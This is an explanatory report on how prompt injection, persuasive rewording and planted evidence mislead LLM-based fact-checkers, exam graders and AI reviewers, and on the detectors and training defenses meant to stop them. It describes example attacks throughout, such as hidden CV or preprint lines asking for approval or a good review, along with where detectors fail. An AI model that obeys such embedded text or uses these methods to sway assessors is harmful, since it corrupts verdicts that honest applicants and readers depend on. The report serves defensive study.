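# Prompt Injection and Persuasive Framing Against Automated Fact-Checkers and Assessors

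## How automated assessors work and how their input can mislead them

An automated assessor is a computer system that reads a text and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. Some assessors label public claims as true or false, while others grade exam answers, review scientific papers or sort job applications. Many now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to follow written instructions such as a marking scheme. The people who write the texts often have a stake in the result, such as a job applicant who wants an interview or a politician who wants a claim rated true. Some of them will tailor their writing to the assessor, which can give a good verdict to a text that is neither true nor good.

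Such systems are in everyday use. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, has just brought its fact-checking chatbot to five European countries. The chatbot uses only about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists have vetted, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. AI reviewers worked beside human ones at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey there, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, though most reviewers said the AI review had not changed their view of the paper. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running a home-built fact-checking program on 82 photos from X overnight and finding it almost finished by morning.

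### From claim to verdict

An automated fact-checker finds evidence on a claim and labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. To illustrate each stage, suppose a councillor posts that the Eastmere town library doubled its weekly opening hours last year.

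Claim detection determines whether a statement is specific enough to check and whether it would matter if it were false. The library claim passes because opening hours are on record and the councillor is up for re-election. Evidence retrieval then searches a collection of documents or the open web. Here it returns a local newspaper story and the library's old and new timetables, which show 30 hours a week before the change and 40 after it. At the verdict stage, the system compares the claim with the evidence and picks a label. The three common labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. Some systems use only true and false, while AVeriTeC, a test set of 4,568 real-world claims, adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The system labels the library claim refuted and gives a justification of a sentence or two, explaining that an increase from 30 hours to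 40 is a rise of a third.

A checker built on an LLM usually splits the work into more steps than this. *INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that won a 2024 fact-checking competition with six steps, each with its own prompt (the text a developer feeds to the model). The model first restates the claim using its author, date and web address, which settles what "last year" means. It then writes ten questions, such as how many hours the library opened before the change. For each question it proposes search queries, and a search tool returns the five closest documents per query. The model reads these in order, starting with the closest match, and moves on to the next question once a document gives it an answer. It then reaches a verdict from the questions and answers, and writes a summary. Text written by outsiders enters this process first as the claim and later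 as the retrieved documents, and a single document near the top of the list can settle a question.

Rothermel and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment without retrieval, in which the model answered its own questions from memory. With GPT-4o, accuracy on 500 claims dropped only from 72.4% to 71.0%, so the retrieved evidence added little. The model may have already known the answers, since its training data ran into 2023 and probably covered many of the claims. But a model can't rely on memory to check a claim made that day. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built a checker for such claims that combines LLMs with web search, and hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old for comparison. Such a checker depends far more on its search results, which gives whoever wrote the pages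 it finds more influence over its verdicts.

### What an LLM judge is

Graders and AI reviewers need not look anything up. They belong to a broader family, the LLM judges: large language models that someone has prompted or trained to score or compare texts. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

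R = P(X, C)

Here X is the text or set of texts being judged. C is the evaluation context, meaning the task instructions, the criteria, and any worked examples or earlier conversation. P is the model, and R is its output, which can be a number, a label, a ranking, a preference, or an explanation in prose. The verdict stage of a fact-checker fits the same definition, with the claim as X. The retrieved evidence fits most naturally into C, so strangers write part of the context.

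An automated judge gives a single text an absolute score, typically a whole number from 1 to 10. Given two texts, it picks the better one, and given more, it ranks them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order of the two texts in a comparison can affect the result, so evaluators usually run each pair twice, once in each order. An attacker only has to raise one number when the judge scores a single text, but has to beat a rival text, usually without having read it, when the judge compares two. One of the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues review found that absolute scores were easier to manipulate.

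### Rules and material in one stream

The formula separates X from C, but the model processes them together. The judge's software joins the marking scheme and the text to be marked into one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes the most likely next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms and have the database carry them out. Programmers learned to prevent this by writing queries with a marked slot for the user's entry, which the database engine can never treat as a command. LLMs have no equivalent of this slot, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction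 when it should treat it as material to work on.

Developers try to distinguish instructions from outside text by putting delimiters around the outside text, or by attaching role labels that identify one passage as the developer's rules and another as an outside document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that, in an ordinary model, a word starts out with the same numerical representation whether it appears in an instruction or in data (*ASIDE*, 2025). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal representations and found that models identify who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it. If a reference letter contains a sentence written like an examiner's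 instructions, the model may therefore treat that sentence as having some of an examiner's authority.

Assessors have a further problem that better labels alone would not solve, because the text they judge has to affect the verdict. A database can store a name without the name affecting anything else, but a sound argument in an essay should raise the mark. A defense therefore has to let the quality of the text affect the verdict while preventing commands and flattery from doing so, even though all three are expressed in ordinary sentences.

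### Three routes to a wrong verdict

The most direct way to mislead an automated assessor is prompt injection, which here means putting an instruction to the model in the document being assessed. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve that CV for interview. In the library case, the councillor's post might end with a line asking automated checkers to mark the post as supported. The line may be visible to human readers or hidden from them. It contains no information about libraries, and a human fact-checker who noticed it would probably become suspicious.

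Adversarial framing contains no instruction to the assessor. The writer picks wording that shifts the verdict without changing the facts or the quality of the work. The councillor could write that Eastmere's readers, let down for so long, at last have a library that is open twice as much. This is the same false claim, now presented as the end of long neglect. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) studied such rewrites and checked that the new wording had not changed whether the claims were true. They began with 23 persuasion techniques from research on propaganda. Annotators judged 690 rewritten claims against the evidence, without seeing the originals, and the researchers dropped eight techniques that kept the original label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among the remaining 15, under 1.5% of the rewrites had turned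 a true claim false or a false one true. The researchers did not require the meaning to stay identical, so a rewrite can be vaguer than the original. Whether a vaguer claim is still the same claim is debatable, and it affects how much blame the checker deserves for getting it wrong.

The last route is evidence planting, in which someone leaves the claim unchanged but publishes false or slanted material where a fact-checker is likely to find it. A friend of the councillor might put up a local history page stating that the library used to open 20 hours a week. If the checker retrieves that page and trusts it over the old timetable, 40 hours will appear to be double, and the verdict can be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

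*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between instructions and data with two imaginary websites that sell airline tickets. One contains an instruction for AI shopping assistants to disregard cheaper sellers. The other contains a statement that the seller will refund 90% of the price after three days. That statement is an attack only if the seller is lying, which can't be determined from the text alone. Planted evidence is the clearest case of such malicious data. Framing is similar but need not add any falsehood of its own. This makes it awkward to condemn, because an honest author with a good case also chooses persuasive words.

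Two reviews sort the attacks differently. Liu and colleagues group 53 published attacks on fact-checkers by what the attacker alters. Thirty-eight change or generate claims, 13 target the evidence, and two build matched pairs of claim and evidence. Within these groups, they note which stage an attack targets, retrieval or verdict, and how large the edit is, from single characters to whole articles. Evidence planting belongs in the evidence group, and framing belongs in the claim group with cruder tricks such as typing errors and swapped synonyms. The matched pairs are more like laboratory tests than real attempts to deceive, since they are meant to show that a model has learned shortcuts from its training data. The scheme has no class for embedded instructions, which is understandable, since much of the work it covers concerns older classifiers that were not built to follow instructions.

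Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works, kept 45, and sorted them by the role the automated judge plays: the target of an attack, a tool for attacking something else, a defence, the thing under evaluation, or a measuring instrument in other security research. (Their abstract omits the judge under evaluation.) They divide attacks on judges by timing. Training-time attacks tamper with the judge before anyone uses it, for example by adding poisoned examples to its training data. Inference-time attacks come through the input once the judge is in use, and include injected instructions and small changes to the surface of a text. They also class edits to the marking criteria as training-time attacks, which is slightly odd because rewriting the criteria changes neither the model nor its training data.

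### The author as attacker

In most of these cases the attacker wrote the submitted text. Li and colleagues call this a content-author attack and give exam answers, coding competition entries and posts awaiting moderation as typical settings. The author is allowed to submit text and controls everything in it, but cannot change the judge's instructions or underlying model, alter the text in transit, or read competitors' entries. Al Masoud and colleagues report a comparison of this position with that of an insider who can tamper with the judge's prompt. The insider's attacks had a success rate 15 percentage points higher on average, but few job applicants have that access.

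Digital signatures and encryption don't stop an applicant from hiding a line in a CV to mislead an automated assessor. A signature shows that a document comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it since, and both are true of this CV. Encryption protects a document in transit, but the applicant adds the hidden line before sending it.

Attackers differ in how much they can learn about the assessor. Leite and colleagues model a blind attacker, who picks a persuasion technique at random, and an attacker who can query the classifier and keep the most damaging rewrite. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) assumes an attacker between these two, who sees only the scores and has a limited number of tries. The best-informed attackers know the judge's prompt and scoring rules, or can inspect the inner workings of a model. The practical importance of an alarming result depends partly on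 which of these attackers it assumes. A job applicant usually gets one attempt and no explanation, while a company entering its model in a public ranking may be able to try again every week.

*CiteShade* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved sources, describes an attacker who plants evidence by controlling exactly one source and can write almost anything in it. The attacker cannot alter the question, the model or the search tool, cannot remove or reorder the other sources, and does not see what the search returns. At least one of the other sources still supports the right answer. Knowing who published a page helps here, which is the idea behind NewsGuard's list of vetted outlets. But the attacker in *CiteShade* tries to make the system give a false answer and cite a trusted source that contains no evidence for it, so that the source's reputation makes the answer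 more credible.

### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the verdict as the attacker wants. Leite and colleagues count only claims that the system judged correctly to begin with:

attack success rate = (claims judged correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the attack)

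Suppose a checker gets 80 of 100 claims right. An attacker rewords all 100, and 20 of those 80 verdicts flip to wrong. The attack success rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If the 20 claims the checker originally got wrong stay wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, so the same 20 flipped verdicts produce both a 25% success rate and a 20-point loss of accuracy. But accuracy also depends on what happens to the original errors. If the rewording corrected five of them, accuracy would be 65% and the success rate would still be 25%.

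Leite and colleagues split the rate further into evasion, where a false claim passes as true, and sabotage, where a true claim gets rejected. The councillor wants evasion, while a rival trying to discredit an accurate report would want sabotage.

Other studies use the same name for different quantities. *Turning Bias into Bugs* counts an attack as successful whenever the restyled answer scores higher than the original, so a move from 6 to 7 out of 10 counts even if the pass mark is 5. Li and colleagues use one rule when the judge scores answers and another when it compares them. Under the scoring rule, an attack succeeds if the score rises by more than the measured quality of the answer does. Under the comparing rule, it succeeds each time the judge fails to choose the better answer, even if the judge would have made the same mistake without the attack. Their strongest attack on judges of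 translations reached 94.55% under the scoring rule and 51.06% under the comparing rule. Some of this gap may come from the difference in counting, so the two numbers are not enough to conclude that comparison is nearly twice as safe.

Measures of attacks on fact-checkers can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues list an attack success rate, which counts only the exact reversal the attacker intended, and a "system fail rate", which counts any wrong verdict. If the doctored library page left the checker undecided, that would count as a system failure but not as a successful attack, even though the result might satisfy the councillor.

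### Four views on protection

Opinions differ on how to protect an assessor. Some favor a detector that screens each text before the assessor reads it, looking for known patterns, statistical oddities or features a trained classifier has learned to flag. Others want developers to build models that ignore embedded instructions, either through training or through designs such as *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which carries a label for the origin of each passage through every layer of the model. Schlichtkrull argues that an assessor has to check a text's claims against outside evidence and weigh the reliability of the source, since a lie contains no instruction to detect or ignore. A fourth view is that some risk will remain despite these measures, so a person should give any verdict that matters, with the machine as an aid.

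## The case for screening inputs: patterns, statistics and trained classifiers

A detector's main attraction is that it works with any assessor. A university that rents a grading model from a large company can't retrain the model but can filter its inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the cheapest defense to deploy for this reason. Detectors are often fast as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, put a keyword scan at well under a millisecond per text and a call to a leading language model at about 1.5 seconds. Even the slower method would screen 10,000 submissions in a little over four hours.

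Detection also leaves a record that a person can check. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, searched a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box asking for an "ultimately good review". He posted the finding on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. An AI reviewer that disregarded the line would have produced a fair review, but nobody would have learned of the attempt.

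### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors reduce a text to one number and compare it with a limit. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Li and colleagues use, the rule is

flag x if M(x) > τ

Here x is the submission, M(x) is its detection score and τ (tau) is the threshold. The score might be a count of suspicious phrases, a measure of how improbable the wording is, or a probability from a trained classifier. Whoever runs the detector chooses τ. Raising it lets more attacks through, and lowering it flags more honest work.

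A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives two extreme examples, both detectors built from the same small language model. The one from the company ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught 8% of the instructions planted in outside material. The one from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that overall accuracy hides this problem, and that researchers should compare detectors at thresholds where false positives are rare.

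### Known phrases and hidden text

The simplest detectors look for phrases that have appeared in earlier attacks, such as commands to disregard previous instructions. Developers usually write these as regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for small variations in wording. The detector adds up the matches in a submission, sometimes giving more weight to the more alarming ones.

Pattern matching works well on blunt attacks. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the pattern-matching part of an open-source detector called prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three published collections. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones that lacked such wording. Paraphrasing or translating an attack can be enough to avoid a match. The method also flags attacks that are only quoted, so an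 honest paper about prompt injection may match several patterns.

Comparing a file with its printed appearance helps with the quotation problem, since an honest author has no reason to hide a quotation. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool extracts each block of text from the file and compares short stretches of it with ten typical attack phrases. It uses sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, so a close paraphrase can also match. If a stretch looks suspicious, the tool makes an image of the part of the page where the block appears and reads the text in the image with optical character recognition (OCR). Words that are in the file but missing from the OCR result count as hidden. PhantomLint raises an alarm only when the hidden words overlap with the suspicious stretch.

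This procedure doesn't depend on how the author concealed the text. Murray tried nine kinds of concealment in 26 test documents, and the tool found the instruction every time. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly CVs and preprints, and did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Checking took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, or about two and a half days for the whole conference.

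The perfect catch rate partly reflects how the real documents were found. Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases known from earlier attacks, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. A hidden instruction in unfamiliar words might never reach the OCR step. Murray designed the tool so that another detector can replace the phrase list, which would help if that detector is better at recognizing new wording.

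Another option is to flag all hidden text, but this would produce many more flags. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Some applicants were hiding keyword lists long before they began hiding instructions. Even a hidden instruction may not be an attempt to get a better verdict. Murray found a preprint whose hidden text asked AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could catch reviewers who had delegated the job to a chatbot.

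PhantomLint lets visible instructions through by design, so it would not flag the Eastmere councillor's post if the line to automated checkers were in plain view. It also starts from the text stored in the file, so it has nothing to compare when an instruction is drawn as part of a picture. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with documents, because detectors can miss text in the page image if they inspect only embedded text, and text hidden in the file if they rely only on OCR.

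### Improbable wording

Some attackers use a program to search for strings of characters that push a model toward a chosen answer. The strings often look like gibberish, and a perplexity filter takes advantage of this. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it) )

The model gives each of the text's n tokens a probability based on the tokens before it. The formula averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities and then takes the exponential. Ordinary prose gets a lower value than gibberish because its words are more predictable.

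A short string may barely change a long document's overall perplexity, so a windowed filter calculates perplexity separately for each stretch of text. Suppose an essay has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are gibberish, and the average negative log probability is 3 for the ordinary tokens and 10 for the gibberish. The average for the whole essay is 3.14, so the gibberish raises its perplexity only from about 20 to about 23. A window that contains only the gibberish has a perplexity of about 22,000.

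Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions. Each caught every string that one search program had produced and passed every prompt in a comparison set of plainly worded requests. On a broader set of ordinary prompts, the filters flagged some harmless ones. One reason, according to the Google report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that computer code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally hard to predict. This makes a perplexity filter a poor choice for screening programming assignments. The report also notes that the filter may add almost no computation, since a model already calculates these probabilities as it processes text.

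The more serious weakness is that most people who try to influence an assessor write in ordinary sentences. The line Brown found is fluent English, so its perplexity would probably be normal.

### Trained classifiers

Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish attacks from harmless text. They show a small language model thousands of labeled examples of each and adjust it until it gives high probabilities to attacks and low ones to harmless text. The classifier usually flags text with a probability above 0.5. Classifiers can recognize paraphrases that a list of known attacks would miss, but their performance depends heavily on the training examples.

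Liu tested fifteen released detectors of this type, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two of the test sets, including AgentDojo, contained the kind of material that AI agents receive when they use tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. A third, BIPIA, contained emails, tables and answers to coding questions with instructions inserted into them. For each test, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

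PIGuard's training data explains this, because it included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The exact attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of documents. Liu also found that PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the second agent set, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the test inputs that contained those instructions and 55.8% of those that contained new ones, so training on an instruction did not help PIGuard detect it in unfamiliar text. With its default threshold, PIGuard also gave the maximum score to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated.

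The best detector on the two agent sets, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% and 100% of their injections but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and recommends testing them on the texts they will screen. None of Liu's test sets consists of essays, CVs or scientific papers, so a university can't use these results to choose an essay filter and would have to test candidate filters on its students' past work.

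Detectors are especially prone to wrongly flagging harmless texts on certain subjects, such as security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The detector still wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts from public sources. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on these texts. More training on harmless lookalikes almost eliminated the errors on lookalikes that the researchers had put together, but left most of the errors on the public texts.

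Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary submissions should be much lower. But a computer security conference receives texts like these every year, and an automatic filter would treat some of its most relevant papers as attacks.

### A second language model

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a second LLM whether the submission contains an injection. The answer can be a plain yes or no, or a score. Liu's study used the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Yes" rather than "No" as the score.

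A capable model screens inputs well. Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed 11.8% of the attacks and accepted 97.9% of the harmless inputs. A trained classifier missed 23.1% and accepted 67.2%, while a set of keyword rules missed 65.1% and accepted 73.3%. The rules processed the whole set in a tenth of a second, compared with about eleven minutes for GPT-4o. The researchers then built a system that predicts which of the faster detectors are reliable for a given input and calls GPT-4o only when their votes are too divided. It missed 6.3% of attacks, accepted 92.8% of harmless inputs and took about 40% less time than GPT-4o alone.

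The wording of the question strongly affects the results. Fomin tried four versions on the same prompts, and the catch rate ranged from 11% to 93%. False positives increased too, from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version with the highest catch rate, which told the model to act as a security analyst, flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

Liu's question was whether a text was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. With this wording, one model caught 57.4% of the injections in AgentDojo, which all call for actions such as sending money, but only 1% of the BIPIA injections that change how the model answers the user's own question. An applicant who hides a request for a high score is also trying to change an answer rather than trigger a separate action. A hiring company that copied Liu's question, which was designed for AI agents, could therefore miss most of the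 attacks it cares about. A question about attempts to influence the verdict may work better, but Liu did not test other wordings.

The second model also has the same basic weakness as the assessor, so an embedded instruction can mislead it as well.

### Reading a model's activations

As an LLM reads a text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. Like the model's reply, these numbers are evidence of how it processed the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a probe based on the idea that models trained to follow instructions must represent somewhere whether a text contains an instruction.

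PIShield passes the submission once through an unmodified LLM, by default Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It takes the activations at the last token, because the model has by then combined information from all the earlier ones. These numbers form a vector h, and the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w set how much each number counts for or against an injection, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. PIShield flags the text if p is above 0.5. The researchers fitted w and b using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with inserted instructions. They trained a separate probe for every layer on 80% of these examples and kept the layer that did best on the other 20%.

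In the researchers' tests, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. PromptArmor, which asks an LLM directly, had a similar false positive rate of 1.3% but missed 45.9% of attacks. PIShield took 0.03 seconds per text, and PromptArmor took about one second. PIShield also remained effective in the researchers' own test with an attacker who could inspect it. No layer gave good results in a version of Llama without instruction training, which supports the idea behind the method.

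Other results suggest that these error rates are optimistic for new kinds of text. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, Fomin's own probe caught 68.2% of the instructions planted in outside material. This was well above the 46.0% for the best usable question put to an LLM, but far below PIShield's figure. Fomin also found, as Liu notes, that probes do worse on a dataset they weren't trained on.

PIShield detects instructions, whatever their purpose. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag data that legitimately contains them. An exam answer on how to evacuate a building, for example, is almost entirely instructions. PIShield is also unsuited to attacks that contain no instructions, such as the councillor's remark that Eastmere's readers had been let down for so long, or the friend's web page with the false opening hours. Phrase lists and classifiers trained on injections have the same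 weakness, and neither text is improbable enough to trigger a perplexity filter.

### Detectors in front of an LLM judge

Most of these tests concern AI agents or chatbots. The broadest comparison of attacks and defenses for judges in this report is RobustJudge, a testing framework by Li and colleagues that covers 15 attacks, 8 defenses and 13 models. Its eight tasks include translation, summarization, programming and mathematics. For each question, the researchers took a good reference answer and had a model write a deliberately poor one, which they checked by hand. They then altered the poor answer with each attack to see whether a judge would score it higher or prefer it to the good answer.

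Eight of the attacks follow a fixed recipe, and the other seven use automated search. Of the eight, six add prepared text to the answer, one submits a blank answer and one repeats the answer many times. The most successful attack, with the 94.55% success rate on translation scores mentioned earlier, combines several pieces of prepared text. It came first against all four judges in that experiment, in both scoring and comparison. Attacks found by searches that relied on a model's inner workings transferred poorly to other models, at least within the limited number of attempts the researchers allowed. These results are encouraging for detection, since prepared text is easier to recognize than a string tailored to one judge.

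Judges were easier to mislead where quality is partly a matter of taste. Across three attacks, four judges failed to choose the better answer in 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries and 69.6% of comparisons of news summaries. The rates were around 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. These figures include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack.

Li and colleagues also compared ten judges under seven attacks and found that no type of model was consistently safe. Attacks raised GPT-5's scores in 82.8% of attempts, but usually only slightly. The lowest rate was 62.3%, for JudgeLM-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. The judge's prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Under one attack, Mistral-7B chose the wrong translation 37.5% of the time with one widely used prompt and 96.3% with another.

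The researchers tested the eight defenses on translation only. Three are detectors: a perplexity filter, a windowed perplexity filter and a simple LLM detector. The other five leave the answer in place and try to make the judge less responsive to the attack. Re-tokenization splits words into unusual pieces, delimiters mark where the answer begins and ends, and the rest add reminders, warnings or reserved markers to the prompt.

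| Defense | Attack success remaining | Harmless inputs preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Reminder after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Reserved markers (adapted StruQ) | 59.8% | 84.1% |

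Without a defense, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time (66% in the matching test for reserved markers). Delimiters, reminders and warnings therefore had no measurable effect. All three detectors cut the success rate by more than half, but even the LLM detector, which accepted the most harmless answers, rejected one in three of them. Results also varied widely between the six translation directions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the LLM detector's acceptance rate on harmless answers.

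For detectors, the last column shows the share of harmless answers accepted, while for the other defenses it shows how closely the judge's scores on harmless answers matched the original scores. A slightly changed score is less serious than a rejected answer, so the 29.7% for re-tokenization and the 43.3% for the perplexity filter are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues rank the LLM detector first on an average that weights successful attacks and harm to honest inputs equally. If attacks counted for 40% and honest inputs for 60%, delimiters would rank above the LLM detector even though they stopped no attacks. The better argument for detection is that this LLM detector was basic, and a stronger model with a better question could probably improve on its 66.7%. GPT-4o accepted 97.9% of harmless inputs in Zhang and colleagues' test, although the texts were different.

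RobustJudge also includes a test of PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud that gives scores from 0 to 10. Six existing attacks barely changed the scores of a flawed answer, and a search guided by the scores produced no stable rise. The researchers then padded the answer with repetitive, irrelevant text. The standard version's overall score ranged from about 4 to about 8 depending on the length of the padding, while the more advanced version's score dropped to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at another. This was a single example, and Alibaba does not reveal what filters the service has, so the test shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. Such padding is hard for detectors to catch because it contains no instruction, and its repetition is easy to predict, which keeps perplexity low. A simple length limit might have helped more than a detector.

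### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate that looks small can still produce mostly false alarms. Take an invented example in which a university receives 10,000 submissions, 50 of which carry injections. Its detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless submissions. It will correctly flag 45 submissions and miss 5. But there are 9,950 harmless submissions, and 5% of them is about 498. Of the roughly 543 flagged submissions, only 8% contain an injection. In general,

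share of flags that are correct = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of submissions with injections, c is the catch rate and f is the false positive rate. Lowering f to 1% in the example would raise the share of correct flags to 31%. At PhantomLint's rate of 0.09% it would be over 80%, though only if the tool really caught 90% of the injections. If the detector instead rejected harmless work as often as the LLM detector in RobustJudge, there would be more than 3,300 false flags.

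The result depends just as much on how common attacks are, and reliable figures are scarce. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, told The Independent that about 1% of applications contain "resume hacks", including AI prompts. At that rate, 15% of the flags in the example would be correct. If 10% of submissions carried injections, 67% would be correct. ManpowerGroup reports a 10% rate, but its figure counts hidden text of every kind. Research on real job applications may provide better numbers. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes the first systematic study of prompt injection in a widely used application, which covered 200,000 résumés submitted to the recruiting company hireEZ.

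How much the false alarms matter depends on what the university does with flagged submissions. If staff review each one, they check 543 submissions instead of 10,000 and still find 45 of the 50 injections. Their review can be quicker when the detector marks the suspicious passage, as PhantomLint does, than when it gives only a probability. If the university rejected every flagged submission automatically, it would reject about eleven honest submissions for each one that contained an injection.

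## The case for building assessors that ignore embedded instructions

In the university example, the detector missed 5 of the 50 injections, so those five essays would reach the grading model with their instructions intact. If the grader ignored such instructions, the misses would do no harm. The university could then raise the detector's threshold and falsely flag fewer students. A resistant grader would also mark an essay about prompt injection that quotes an attack without acting on the quotation.

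The easiest way to try to make an assessor resist embedded instructions is to change the prompt. Developers can also retrain the model, or split the system so that the part that makes decisions never reads the submission.

### Marking the submission and repeating the task

Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of an essay. A more thorough method inserts a symbol between all the words, so that a sentence in the middle is marked too. Sandwiching repeats the task after the essay, because otherwise the last thing the model reads before it answers may be the attacker's text.

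Both methods take a few minutes to set up, add little to the cost of a call and work with rented models, but the evidence for them is weak. Delimiters, reminders and warnings had no measurable effect on attacks in RobustJudge. A model that hasn't been trained to ignore instructions inside the markers is unlikely to do so, because the markers are just more text in the same stream.

### Training a model to obey one channel

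*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in early payphones. The phone network sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset. Phone companies solved the problem by separating the two channels, and StruQ tries to do the same for language models.

StruQ has two parts. The first is an ordinary program, the front end, which receives the developer's prompt and the outside text separately. It joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text, so a job applicant can't forge the boundary between the instructions and the CV. The second part is a model trained to respect that boundary. About half of its training examples are normal. The rest have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the original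 task look finished. The correct response always follows the developer's prompt and ignores the extra instruction. In training, the model minimizes

loss = −log p(y₁ | x)

where x is the input, y₁ is the correct response and p is the probability that the model gives to it.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a phrase specified in the injection. The strongest handwritten attack worked 96% of the time on undefended models, while none worked more than 2% of the time on the StruQ versions. Quality changed little. Against a fixed reference model, Llama's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

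StruQ did less well against automated attacks. It cut the success rate of injections written by a second language model from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Attacks found by a search with access to the model's internals still succeeded more than half the time on both. Of the injections that the second model wrote against the StruQ versions, 68% were close in meaning to the developer's own task. A request for a high mark is always close to a grader's task of giving a mark, so low success rates for unrelated commands may overstate how well such training protects an assessor.

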